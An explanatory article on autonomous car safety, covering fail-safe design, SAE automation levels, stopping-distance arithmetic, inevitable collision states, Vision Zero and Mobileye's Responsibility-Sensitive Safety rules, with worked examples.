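# Human error, mixed traffic and the limits of fail-safe design in autonomous cars

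## Fail-safe design, levels of automation and stopping distance

An autonomous car can do some or all of its own driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) sense the surroundings, and software uses their readings to steer, brake and accelerate. Driverless taxis first carried passengers in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020, and fleets now operate in several American and Chinese cities. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed to come true (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

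Autonomous cars break down, and they share the road with people who make mistakes. Engineers have a well-tried way to handle breakdowns called fail-safe design, which means building a machine so that a fault puts it in a state where it does no harm. Much of the argument over the safety of autonomous cars is about how far fail-safe design works on public roads, and what manufacturers can honestly promise where it does not.

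### A signal that fails to red

The classic fail-safe device is the railway signal. In a simple version, an electric current holds a relay (a switch that a magnet operates) in the position that lights the green lamp. If a wire snaps or the battery runs flat, the magnet releases the switch and the lamp turns red, without anyone having to notice the fault first. In the United States, *Part 236* of the Code of Federal Regulations requires almost every control circuit that affects the safety of trains to follow the closed-circuit principle. The Code's entry *Principle, closed circuit* describes a circuit that normally carries current and, when interrupted, puts whatever it controls in its most restrictive condition.

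The rails form part of such a circuit too. A train's wheels short the circuit, and a broken rail opens it. Either way, the relay loses its current and the signal guarding that stretch of line goes to its most restrictive setting, which means stop or, in some places, proceed slowly, ready to stop.

A red signal is safe, though, only because of how the rest of the railway works. A train can stop safely because the signal behind protects it, and Part 236 requires enough space between signals for a driver to obey each one without emergency braking. Except at level crossings or when people trespass, the track carries only trains, which cannot swerve or overtake. A central system also controls the traffic. Interlocking, a mechanical or electrical linkage between signals and points, prevents two signals from sending trains onto conflicting routes.

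Even a railway track circuit is fail-safe only against certain faults. A stray wire that touches the relay's circuit can feed it current while a train is on the track ahead, so that the signal wrongly shows green. Railway engineers call this a wrong-side failure. The signal can also stay clear over an occupied track when nothing has broken, because rust, sand or grease on the rails can keep the train's wheels from shorting the circuit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this is not a violation if the railway takes adequate precautions wherever it knows of the problem.

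A public road meets none of the railway's three conditions reliably. Stopping is usually harmless at walking pace on a quiet street, but a car that stops in a motorway lane obstructs drivers who do not expect it, and no signal further back holds them off. The road is not closed, either. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses "on-road" to mean publicly accessible roadways that serve cyclists, pedestrians and vehicles with and without automation, a combination usually called mixed traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes a reading of the UN rules that would also count children and animals as "other road users", although nobody can expect them to respond predictably to a vehicle's signals or to traffic rules. For central control, a road has traffic lights and lane markings, but no interlocking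 to stop a lorry from entering a junction on red.

### Machines that keep working after a fault

A car at speed cannot switch off its steering, so its designers also need terms for systems that keep working after a fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found that many publications on automated driving used such terms without defining them, and that existing definitions partly conflicted. Their own definitions start from the safe state, in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and "unreasonable" implies a threshold, so a safe state still carries an acceptable amount of risk.

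A system that maintains a safe state after a fault can be fail-safe, fail-degraded or fail-operational. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and goes to a well-defined condition. A fail-degraded system keeps doing its job, but below its normal performance. For example, the "limp home" mode of a combustion engine lets the driver finish the trip at reduced speed. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job at full normal performance. A system that cannot maintain a safe state is fail-unsafe, whether or not it still runs.

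Many engineers use "fail-operational" more loosely, for any system that keeps working after a fault at least long enough to reach a safe state. This looser sense is more useful for a whole vehicle, because the car must still be able to steer and brake until it reaches an acceptable place.

In the taxonomy's example of electronic steering, two motors turn the steering rack. When motor A develops a fault, a protective mechanism stops it from applying torque, so it does not work against motor B. Motor A has failed safe, but the effect on the steering as a whole depends on motor B. The steering is fail-operational if B alone can supply all the torque that the specification requires, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. If B supplies too little to drive safely, the steering system is fail-unsafe even though motor A failed safe.

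Stolte and colleagues specify that each label holds only for a stated combination of faults, a condition that sales language tends to omit. Car engineers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a design that can handle the loss of either motor may not be able to handle the loss of both. To call a whole system fail-safe without qualification, designers would have to know every combination of faults that can occur, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

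### Who is driving

Whether a person is there to catch a failure depends on the level of automation. SAE International distinguishes six.

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who responds if it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | The driver, with help in either steering or speed | The driver |
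| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | The system steers, brakes and accelerates; the driver watches the road throughout | The driver |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | The system, under set conditions | The driver, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | The system, under set conditions | The system |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | The system, under all conditions | The system |

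The levels describe roles, not skill. According to SAE International, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the driver's role, even while neglecting it. The level also depends on which feature is in use, so the same car may operate at Level 3 in a motorway jam and at Level 2 once the traffic speeds up.

The most important boundary for responsibility is between Levels 2 and 3. SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, but people commonly use the term for Level 2 as well, because the driver is still responsible for everything the car does. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task while it is engaged, and engineers call it an automated driving system. The new UN framework has the same boundary and does not cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

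Level 3 is an awkward middle case between the two. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives the example of a feature for slow, dense traffic on divided highways. When the jam clears or snow starts, the feature alerts the driver, who must then resume driving. Mercedes-Benz sold such a system, for traffic jams at up to 64 km/h, until January 2026, when it withdrew the feature in favour of a planned Level 2 system.

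That feature's operational design domain includes jams, divided highways and dry weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains the term as when and where a feature is specifically designed to function. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, a draft of the UN rules requires manufacturers to state the domain's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users to expect. Companies choose very different domains. Waymo started its Level 4 taxis on the city streets of Phoenix and San Francisco, while Tesla offers its "Full Self-Driving" on roads of every kind, but at Level 2, with a driver who must supervise.

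Limiting a car to a narrow domain can keep it away from snow or motorways, but not from other people's mistakes on a public street. At Level 4, the car also has to deal with its own failures. Stolte and colleagues' second example is a system developed for this purpose by the German research project UNICAR*agil*. While the main software drives, it also keeps planning an emergency path, with a maximum speed for each point along it. A separate detection system watches that path for obstacles. If the main software fails, a selector hands the steering and brakes to a simpler unit called Safe Halt, which follows the emergency path to a minimal risk condition. This is the stopped condition for a car that cannot continue its trip, and it is not necessarily safe. The selector itself must be fail-operational, because even a car that responds to failure by stopping needs some parts to keep working until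 it has stopped.

### Three ways to do harm

These fail-safe mechanisms respond to faults, such as a seized steering motor or a failed camera, but crashes can also have other causes. The system can work as designed and still misjudge the scene, for instance by mistaking a crouching person for a bag of rubbish. Another person can also make a mistake, such as a driver who runs a red light and hits an autonomous car that has done nothing wrong.

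Fail-safe design deals with broken components. It needs an internal sign that a part has stopped working properly, which a blind camera or a dead motor can provide. When the software misjudges a scene, there may be no such sign. The car then drives on with normal diagnostics and a high confidence score for the wrong interpretation. The fault definitions above do not cover this case because they assume that the designers have specified the system sufficiently and considered its technical limitations completely. Industry standards also treat faults and misjudgements as separate subjects.

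When another person makes an error, there may be no fault inside the car to detect or repair. The car can still brake or swerve, and a good one will often avoid the crash, but that depends on driving well and on how much room and time the other person has left it. Crashes can also have several causes. For example, a pedestrian may cross where she should not, the software may recognise her a moment too late, and a worn brake may lengthen the stop. Correcting any one of these might prevent the injury, but fail-safe design addresses only the brake.

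### How far a car travels before it stops

How much room a car needs follows from school physics. Let *v* be its speed, *t* the delay between the moment a hazard becomes visible and the moment the brakes act, and *a* the rate at which the car then slows. During the delay the car keeps its speed and covers *v·t*. Under steady braking it needs *v/a* seconds to stop, at an average speed of *v*/2, and so covers a further *v*²/(2*a*). The stopping distance is the sum:

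*d* = *v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A textbook exercise in Ulearngo's *Putting Equations Together* uses a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s² for dry concrete. This is hard braking, close to the 7.8 m/s² that HyperPhysics' *Auto stopping distance* gives for optimum conditions on a dry road. With the exercise's values, a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) covers 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.8 metres while braking, about 21 metres in all. At 120 km/h, the distances are 16.7 and 79.4 metres, about 96 metres in all. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so it increases nearly sixfold when the speed rises 2.4 times. On wet concrete, for which the exercise uses braking of 5 m/s², the total stopping distance is about 26 metres at 50 km/h and 128 metres at 120 km/h.

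Faster electronics can shorten only the distance a car travels before it starts to brake. Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. With a delay of half a second, the car has barely begun to brake when it reaches her, and it hits her at about 44 km/h. Even with no delay, which is impossible, it hits her at about 26 km/h. Steering might save her if the next lane is empty. Otherwise, the car needs to have been going more slowly. At 30 km/h, with the same half-second delay, it stops in just over 9 metres. But slowing to 30 km/h beside every parked vehicle, in case a child is behind it, would make city journeys longer and slow the traffic behind.

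People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what a manufacturer can promise. Some say that no car in mixed traffic can rule out every collision, because another person can always enter its path too late for it to stop. Others say a manufacturer can at least guarantee that its car will never cause a collision, if the car follows formal rules on distance and right of way and other road users behave within stated assumptions. A third group relies on an attentive driver to watch the road and compensate for the system's errors. A fourth group says a manufacturer need not promise anything about any single crash, as long as automated cars have a better safety record than human drivers.

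## The view that no car can rule out every collision

The argument is that no car can rule out every collision because it controls only its own motion, and other road users can sometimes move into it faster than it can get out of the way. However skilfully the car drives, other people could do something that would end in a collision.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes an automated car waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on every side as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Goodall assumes the car has complete knowledge of its surroundings and reacts almost instantly, but the truck still hits it because the car has nowhere to go. At best, the car can shift a little to soften the impact.

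The example is awkward for fail-safe design because the car has already stopped. Unlike a train at a red signal, it has no protection from behind except the truck driver's attention. Leaving a few metres free in front as an escape route would prevent some crashes of this kind, but another driver may pull into the gap, or the truck may arrive too fast for the gap to help.

### Inevitable collision states

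Roboticists have a more exact version of the argument. Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, bases it on the inevitable collision state, a concept he and a colleague had introduced ten years earlier. A vehicle is in such a state if every trajectory open to it eventually leads to a collision. Formally, let π(*s*, *t*) be the state the vehicle reaches at time *t* if it starts from state *s* and follows trajectory π. Then *s* is an inevitable collision state if, for every π, there is some time *t* ≥ 0 at which π(*s*, *t*) is in collision. A car travelling very fast towards a wall a few metres away is already in one.

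Fraichard deliberately leaves out broken hardware, software bugs and perception errors. He assumes the vehicle works properly and interprets its current situation correctly, so any remaining danger comes from what moves around it and how it decides to respond.

His test case is a robot in a rubbish compactor, where one plate moves towards another at constant speed. Suppose the moving plate is 10 metres from the robot and advances at 1 m/s, the nearest exit is 6 metres to the side, and the robot's top speed is 2 m/s. The robot needs 3 seconds to escape and the plate arrives in 10, so the robot must set off within 7 seconds. After that a collision is inevitable, even though the plate may still be almost 3 metres away. If the robot predicts only 2 seconds ahead, it will detect the danger too late to escape.

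Fraichard then adds a second plate behind the first. A robot that plans for the plates one at a time can dodge the first and end up where it cannot escape the second. A car makes the same mistake if it swerves around an opening door into the path of a bus.

With exact information about how everything around it would move, a car could work out which states to avoid and stay out of them. On a road it has to predict those movements, and Fraichard considers three ways of doing so. The simplest gives each road user one expected path, but any guarantee based on it fails as soon as someone does something else. A conservative prediction covers every place a person could reach. Someone who can run at 3 m/s could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 15 metres after five. Over a long enough period that person could be anywhere on the road, so every state becomes an inevitable collision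 state and the car has no permissible move. The third option assigns probabilities to people's movements, which lets the car drive but can only make a collision unlikely.

Absolute motion safety means that no collision ever happens, whatever others do. Fraichard concludes that nobody can guarantee this among moving obstacles whose behaviour is uncertain. Part of the difficulty is that his definition sets no time limit, although no driver needs to know where a pedestrian could be in an hour. If a car can stop within three seconds, it might seem enough to consider only those three seconds, and Fraichard uses this idea to justify a weaker guarantee.

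### At rest before the impact

Passive motion safety guarantees that if a collision happens, the vehicle will already be at rest. To provide this guarantee, a vehicle must stay out of what Fraichard calls braking inevitable collision states, in which something will hit it before it stops, however it brakes. Braking takes a short, known time, so other people can reach only a limited area in that time and the vehicle can plan for the worst case. Fraichard's motto is "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." He also points out that if everything that moves followed this rule, there would be no collisions.

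*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) used software for constructing mathematical proofs to prove passive safety for a broad class of robot control algorithms. Obstacles in the model can move in any way up to a known top speed, and the proofs also allow for limited errors in the robot's sensors and controls.

A safety guarantee can depend on an assumed top speed for pedestrians. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a simulated car with a "shield", a program that overrides the driving software before the car can enter an unsafe state. The shield protects pedestrians however they behave, provided they move no more than 1 metre in half a second. A running child can move faster than that, and the guarantee does not cover her. The shield also had to brake earlier when sensing delays were longer.

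Passive safety guarantees little for the people involved, because the boxed-in car satisfies it and the truck still hits the car. Mitsch and colleagues note that a passively safe robot may also stop right in front of something that cannot avoid it. They therefore proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, which also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid a collision. Their proof assumes a minimum braking power and a maximum reaction time for everyone else, but no designer can specify a maximum reaction time for a truck driver who is looking at his phone.

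On an ordinary two-way road, a car cannot guarantee even passive safety without trusting oncoming drivers. At 50 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking of 7 m/s², it needs about 2.5 seconds to stop, but an oncoming driver two metres to the side can cross the centre line in about one second. A car that had to allow for this could not pass oncoming traffic at any normal speed. Human drivers pass each other by assuming that others will stay in lane, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules, turns such assumptions into explicit conditions.

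### What worst-case driving costs

Pedestrians hidden behind parked cars show how much speed a car would have to give up. Suppose that a car must be able to stop for anyone who may step out 5 metres ahead. It has a delay of 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², which is about the best a dry road allows. Its stopping distance must not exceed 5 metres:

0.5*v* + *v*²/16 = 5

The solution is *v* = 5.8 m/s, or about 21 km/h. On a wet road, with braking of 5 m/s², the limit is 18 km/h. Even a car with no delay could go no faster than 32 km/h on the dry road. A kilometre takes nearly three minutes at 21 km/h, compared with 72 seconds at 50 km/h.

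*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses an even lower speed. Its rule-based driver, which serves as a model for how to pass a hidden pedestrian, slows to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) before the car's front bumper reaches whatever blocks the view. The driver slows the same way in matching control scenes where it turns out not to need to stop, because it cannot tell the two kinds of scene apart in advance.

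In *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) calculated what ruling out collisions would require in everyday manoeuvres. They assumed an autonomous car with perfect sensors but no connectivity, meaning no radio links to other vehicles or roadside equipment, among human drivers who take between 0.7 and 2.5 seconds to react. Cars in their model accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 4 m/s², about half of what good brakes achieve on a dry road.

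In their first scenario, the car is turning left across oncoming traffic at a junction without a separate green arrow. Vehicles waiting to turn the other way block its view of the lane it has to cross. An oncoming driver cannot see the turning car until 12 metres before the point where their paths meet. Even with a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the driver can stop in time only at 17 mph (27 km/h) or less. This limit assumes gentle braking. With braking of 8 m/s², the same formula gives a limit of about 34 km/h, which is still slower than most traffic with a green light.

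The turning car cannot reliably avoid a collision either. It can brake if the oncoming vehicle comes into view early in the turn, or accelerate out of the way if the vehicle appears late. But if the vehicle is travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h) and appears when the car is between about 28 and 46 degrees into its 90-degree turn, neither braking nor accelerating will prevent a collision.

Shetty and colleagues then asked how long the car would have to wait if it accepted some risk. They set the limit at the estimated crash rate for the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this type, about one in 70,000 turns. To be confident that traffic is light enough, the car must see no oncoming vehicle for 443 seconds, or about 170 seconds if it can rely on its own evasive action. These waiting times are less robust than the speed limit of 27 km/h because they assume 99.99 per cent confidence and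 a car with no earlier data on the junction. At 95 per cent confidence, the 443 seconds fall to about 144, and a fleet that had recorded traffic there for months would need even less time.

A green light does not guarantee that cross traffic will stop. At a junction in North Bethesda, Maryland, detectors counted an average of 1.91 red-light violations on one approach between noon and 12:15. The lights go through six cycles in that time, so there was roughly one violation for every three cycles. A car that had to be certain of its safety would need to wait at a green light until it could see that the cross traffic had stopped.

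The third problem is predicting what drivers will do when a car merges onto a motorway. To guarantee a safe merge, the car needs a gap large enough to avoid a collision even if the vehicle in front brakes to a halt and, at the same time, the driver behind accelerates before noticing the merging car. Shetty and colleagues compared this gap with gaps recorded on the US-101 freeway during one morning rush hour. They also calculated the gap needed if only the vehicle in front brakes.

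| Time | Traffic speed | Observed gap | Gap needed if the vehicle in front stops | Gap needed if the driver behind also accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:50–8:05 | 48 km/h | 43 m | 52 m | 94 m |
| 8:05–8:20 | 41 km/h | 36 m | 46 m | 84 m |
| 8:20–8:35 | 35 km/h | 27 m | 41 m | 76 m |

Better brakes would hardly reduce the smaller of the two required gaps. If all three vehicles start at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out, and most of the remaining gap is the distance they cover while reacting. At 48 km/h, the driver behind covers 33 metres of this at the 2.5-second reaction time used in the calculation. Only about one driver in twenty reacts more slowly. With a more typical reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the observed gaps would have been just large enough in the first two periods. So a merge that is safe with most drivers behind is not safe with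 all of them, and the merging car cannot determine beforehand how quickly the driver behind will react.

Shetty and colleagues conclude that a car with guaranteed safety could not merge or make unprotected left turns in common traffic. Companies avoid this by giving up the guarantee. Fraichard (2017) wrote in *Will the driver Seat Ever be Empty?* that most, if not all, self-driving vehicles relied on probabilities.

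Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) make the accepted risk explicit in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*. They observe that a car required to be certain of safety may be unable to move until it has seen the whole of a hidden area. Their method instead lets the designer choose a small number ε and requires the probability of staying safe to be at least 1 − ε. The car estimates this probability by simulating many possible continuations, some with pedestrians emerging from the hidden area. If the estimate gets too low, the method restricts the car's speed and acceleration until the estimate recovers. The method guarantees only a probability of safety, and the guarantee is only as good as the model of how often pedestrians appear and how they move.

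Another drawback of worst-case driving is that people adapt to it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, discuss the "freezing robot problem": if a vehicle always gives way, pedestrians learn to step in front of it and it makes no progress. An urban planner writing in The Conversation expects that if he could trust cars not to hit him, he would cycle by the most direct route, in the traffic lane and at his own pace. He thinks that even a few hundred cyclists doing this at rush hour would cause long queues in his town.

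Soni and Fox's solution is a vehicle that sometimes does not yield. They tested it with 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. A game-theoretic model determined when the vehicle kept its speed and when it slowed to half. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts, but this figure is a poor guide to real streets because the vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s and the walkers had to take unnaturally small steps. The trial also had three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop control, and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three cases are not many, but they fit the prediction that people act more aggressively around a vehicle they expect to stop.

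### Human drivers cannot meet the standard either

A common objection is that the argument applies equally to human drivers, since a person in the boxed-in car could not escape the truck either and might not even see it coming. This is correct, so the impossibility of ruling out every collision is no reason to prefer human drivers. But Goodall was answering people who expect future sensors and algorithms to eliminate all crashes, and the argument works against them.

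Shetty and colleagues report that companies have claimed autonomous cars will eventually eliminate the 94 per cent of crashes that human error causes. The figure comes from a 2008 American government survey, which assigned the "critical reason" for a crash to the driver in 94 per cent of cases but stated that this was not meant to blame drivers. The category includes false assumptions about what others were going to do, which software can also make. According to Shetty and colleagues, about half of crashes involve overt errors, such as drunk driving or breaking traffic rules. The International Transport Forum's *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018) adds that some of the errors are made by pedestrians and cyclists, who will not be automated.

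The argument proves that no car can offer an absolute guarantee at a useful speed, but not that the risk is high. For every way of driving, some behaviour by other road users would cause a collision, but that behaviour may be extremely rare. To estimate the risk from hidden pedestrians, Shetty and colleagues considered a car that first gets a clear view of a pedestrian crossing from 3 or 4 metres away, when it is travelling too fast to stop. On average, one inattentive pedestrian per minute hurries across. The probability that someone is in a position where neither braking nor accelerating helps is between 1.25 and 1.58 per cent. Most such conflicts end without a crash because someone swerves or jumps back. Allowing for this, Shetty and colleagues estimate about 2.8 collisions per million of these situations.

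They call this figure "significantly high", and they expect the true one to be considerably higher, because they had to borrow the ratio of conflicts to crashes from studies of vehicles. Whether the figure is high depends on how often the situation occurs. A car that met it ten times a day would have one such collision in about a hundred years, and a fleet of 10,000 such cars would have about a hundred a year. The impossibility argument cannot settle whether that rate is acceptable, because it applies equally to one collision a century and one a week.

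### Roads that forgive mistakes

People who accept the argument usually want to change roads as well as cars. They say that if nobody can rule out collisions, roads should at least make them survivable. This is the idea behind the Safe System, an approach to road safety with roots in Sweden, whose parliament adopted it in 1997 under the name Vision Zero. It aims to eliminate road deaths and serious injuries but does not require eliminating all crashes.

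The International Transport Forum lists four principles: people make mistakes that lead to crashes; the human body can tolerate only limited force; those who design, build, manage and use roads and vehicles share responsibility for preventing serious harm; and all parts of the system should be strong enough that if one fails, the others still protect people. A road designed to protect people when humans make mistakes also protects them when machines do, so the Forum recommends keeping the approach as a fallback however good automated driving becomes.

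Lowering speeds is the most direct way to apply these principles. The energy of a moving vehicle grows with the square of its speed, so at 30 km/h it has 36 per cent of the energy it has at 50 km/h. For the boxed-in car, the truck's speed and automatic emergency brakes therefore matter more than any software in the waiting car.

Shetty and colleagues propose supplying the missing information instead. For traffic at 30 mph (48 km/h), they calculate that a roadside sensor 56 metres before the junction could warn even a slow-reacting driver about a car turning left. Such equipment is expensive and gives hackers a way in, and the International Transport Forum advises that avoiding a crash should never depend on a shared external channel alone. A warning would help the boxed-in car only if the truck driver received it and responded.

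Physical separation removes some conflicts entirely. A barrier between opposing lanes stops drifting drivers from crossing into oncoming traffic, and a separate cycle path keeps wobbling cyclists away from cars. Streets reserved for autonomous vehicles would go further, giving them something like a railway's closed track. The planner in The Conversation doubts that cities which struggle to maintain their existing streets can afford to build new ones. Restricting where people may walk and cycle would be cheaper, but he objects that streets are public property, which people also use for commerce, conversation and protest.

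## The view that a car can guarantee never to cause a collision

A car that cannot avoid every collision might still be able to guarantee that it never causes one. Engineers at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, developed the best-known version of this guarantee, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) accept that absolute safety is impossible and base their standard on the duty of care in tort law, the law on compensation for harm.

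The duty of care requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could hurt others, and courts decide case by case what is reasonable. RSS uses formulas that a computer can check to define the worst behaviour a careful driver would reasonably expect from others.

The formulas must match people's judgement of who was careless, and engineers must be able to prove that a car obeys them. The formulas must also let the car make progress. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody behind has to adjust, because such a car would block traffic in most societies. Under RSS, a car may pull in ahead of another driver and make them slow down, as long as it leaves them enough distance to do so.

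RSS covers only the car's decisions. It assumes that the hardware and software run without errors and leaves faults to other standards.

### Five rules and a proper response

RSS formalises five rules of common sense:

1. Do not hit the car ahead from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you right of way, even if the law is on your side.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
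5. If you can avoid a collision without causing another, you must.

Under the third rule, a car with a green light must still brake for a vehicle stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to stop.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Which car must act depends on how the danger arose. Cars in the same lane are already close sideways, so the danger begins when the follower gets too near, and the follower must brake. If the cars are side by side, and so already close lengthwise, the danger begins when one drifts towards the other, and the drifting car must straighten up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the required action the proper response.

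The safe sideways distance leaves room for both cars to accelerate towards each other during their response time and then correct, with a small margin left over. Under RSS, a car can pass oncoming traffic on a two-way road because it is allowed to assume that an oncoming driver who drifts will do so only gently and will correct in time.

### The safe following distance

For a car behind another in the same lane, the safe distance is

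d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. Afterwards it commits to braking at b_min or harder. The last parameter, b_max, is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

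The formula assumes that the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the distance the front car travels while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.25 metres before it responds and 120.1 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 79 metres, whereas a driver who keeps the usual two-second gap leaves 60 metres.

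The result depends heavily on how hard the rear car promises to brake:

| b_min | Safe distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| 4 m/s² | 79 m |
| 5 m/s² | 55 m |
| 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| 8 m/s² | 19 m |

A car may use a high value of b_min only if its brakes, tyres and the road can deliver that braking. On wet concrete that allows braking of 5 m/s², a car that keeps a gap of 19 metres has no guarantee that it will not cause a collision. But a low value makes the car hard to use in traffic. In discussing another problem, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a gap of 45 metres at this speed because drivers commonly keep much less. With the other values unchanged, their formula gives a gap shorter than 45 metres only if b_min is above about 5.6 m/s².

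Response time matters too. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving functions that run on computers outside the vehicle, where a slow network would delay the car's response. In the example above, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds nearly 5 metres.

A long gap also tempts other drivers to pull into it. Suppose one pulls in 40 metres ahead at the same 30 m/s. The distance is now unsafe, and under RSS the driver who cut in created the danger, but the fifth rule still requires the car behind to escape the danger if it can. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it restores a safe distance in about 1.2 seconds and slows to about 91 km/h. The recovery is quick because a slower car needs a shorter gap, but everyone behind has to slow down as well, and another driver can then pull into the new gap.

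If the driver who cut in brakes hard at once, the car behind has to brake much harder than 4 m/s² to avoid hitting him. If he cuts in only 10 metres ahead and brakes hard, even braking as hard as he does is not enough, because the car covers 15 metres before its brakes act. The car then hits him from behind but is still not responsible under RSS. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) suggests treating the safe distance as a heavily weighted preference, because if it were an absolute condition, the planning software would find no permitted plan after an illegal cut-in.

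### What the proof establishes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that the rear car never hits the front car. The rear car sets off only when the distance is safe, and no collision can happen while it stays safe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the gap is still just long enough for the rear car to respond and stop behind the front car. The proper response therefore brings it back to a safe distance or to a standstill without a collision. From a standstill, it may move off only when the distance is safe again, and the same argument applies. The proof thus covers a trip of any length, and the car never has to predict where others will be a minute later.

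The same reasoning extends to many vehicles because each pair can be treated separately. The car works out a limit on its acceleration for each neighbour and obeys the strictest. This works only if the limits never conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever someone approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up for one driver and brake for another. The basic rules therefore put the duty on the follower alone.

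*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the lengthwise part of the model with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about moving systems, and confirmed that this part excludes collisions. It also translated the model into computer code for testing in simulation. The proof check can find a mistake in the algebra, but the proof still assumes that real drivers brake no harder than b_max.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if everyone follows the rules. They call this "utopia" and extend the proof to road users who cannot see each other. For a single car among human drivers, they guarantee only that it will never be responsible for a collision. They define a road user as responsible if it failed to make the proper response, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible, by definition. This guarantee is useful only if the rules match what people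 mean by causing a collision.

A car can follow the rules of RSS and still crash, as in a case that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe. A car is following another at a safe distance on a highway when the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle. The car behind can't swerve because there is traffic beside it, and it hits the stationary vehicle. It made no mistake under RSS, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping its own safe distance. The driver who swerved did break the rules, but his car was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such a crash may have no clearly responsible party.

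The definition can also count against helpful drivers. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS gives problematic results when a vehicle departs from the proper response and other road users benefit. It proposes instead measuring how much each road user's movement reduces others' options for avoiding a collision.

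### People the car cannot see

The fourth rule concerns hidden road users, such as a child behind a parked car. RSS sets a maximum speed at which they can reasonably be expected to move. The car must drive so that it can respond properly to anyone who emerges at or below that speed, and it may treat anything faster as unreasonable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let this maximum vary with the place and with who has priority there.

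A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose a pedestrian comes into view 1.5 metres to the side of the car's path, and the car starts braking 0.5 seconds later at 7 m/s². To avoid hitting her with its front, the car must either stop before her line of travel or reach that line before she enters its path. It can always do one or the other if its speed is at most 7 × 2 × (T − 0.5) m/s, where T is the time in seconds she needs to cover the 1.5 metres.

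If designers assume that hidden pedestrians move at no more than 1 m/s, a slow walk, the car can pass at 50 km/h. At 1.5 m/s, the limit falls to 25 km/h, and at 2 m/s to 13 km/h. The same formula gives all three limits, but it cannot establish what speed to assume for a child.

For pedestrians in plain view, the rules depend on who has priority. On a residential street the pedestrian does, and a car must keep clear of everywhere she could get to before stopping. At a crossing where she has a red light, the car has priority and may assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car can still stop, it must do so. If she steps out later and the car hits her, the car is not responsible under RSS, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that it can approach at normal speed.

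### Checking every lawful movement

Other researchers test the car's plan against everything that other road users could lawfully do. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes software that computes the area another vehicle could physically reach, then removes the parts it could reach only by breaking a traffic rule. On a road with a no-passing sign, for instance, the software removes the movements in which the other car overtakes. The autonomous car then plans a path that avoids the remaining area.

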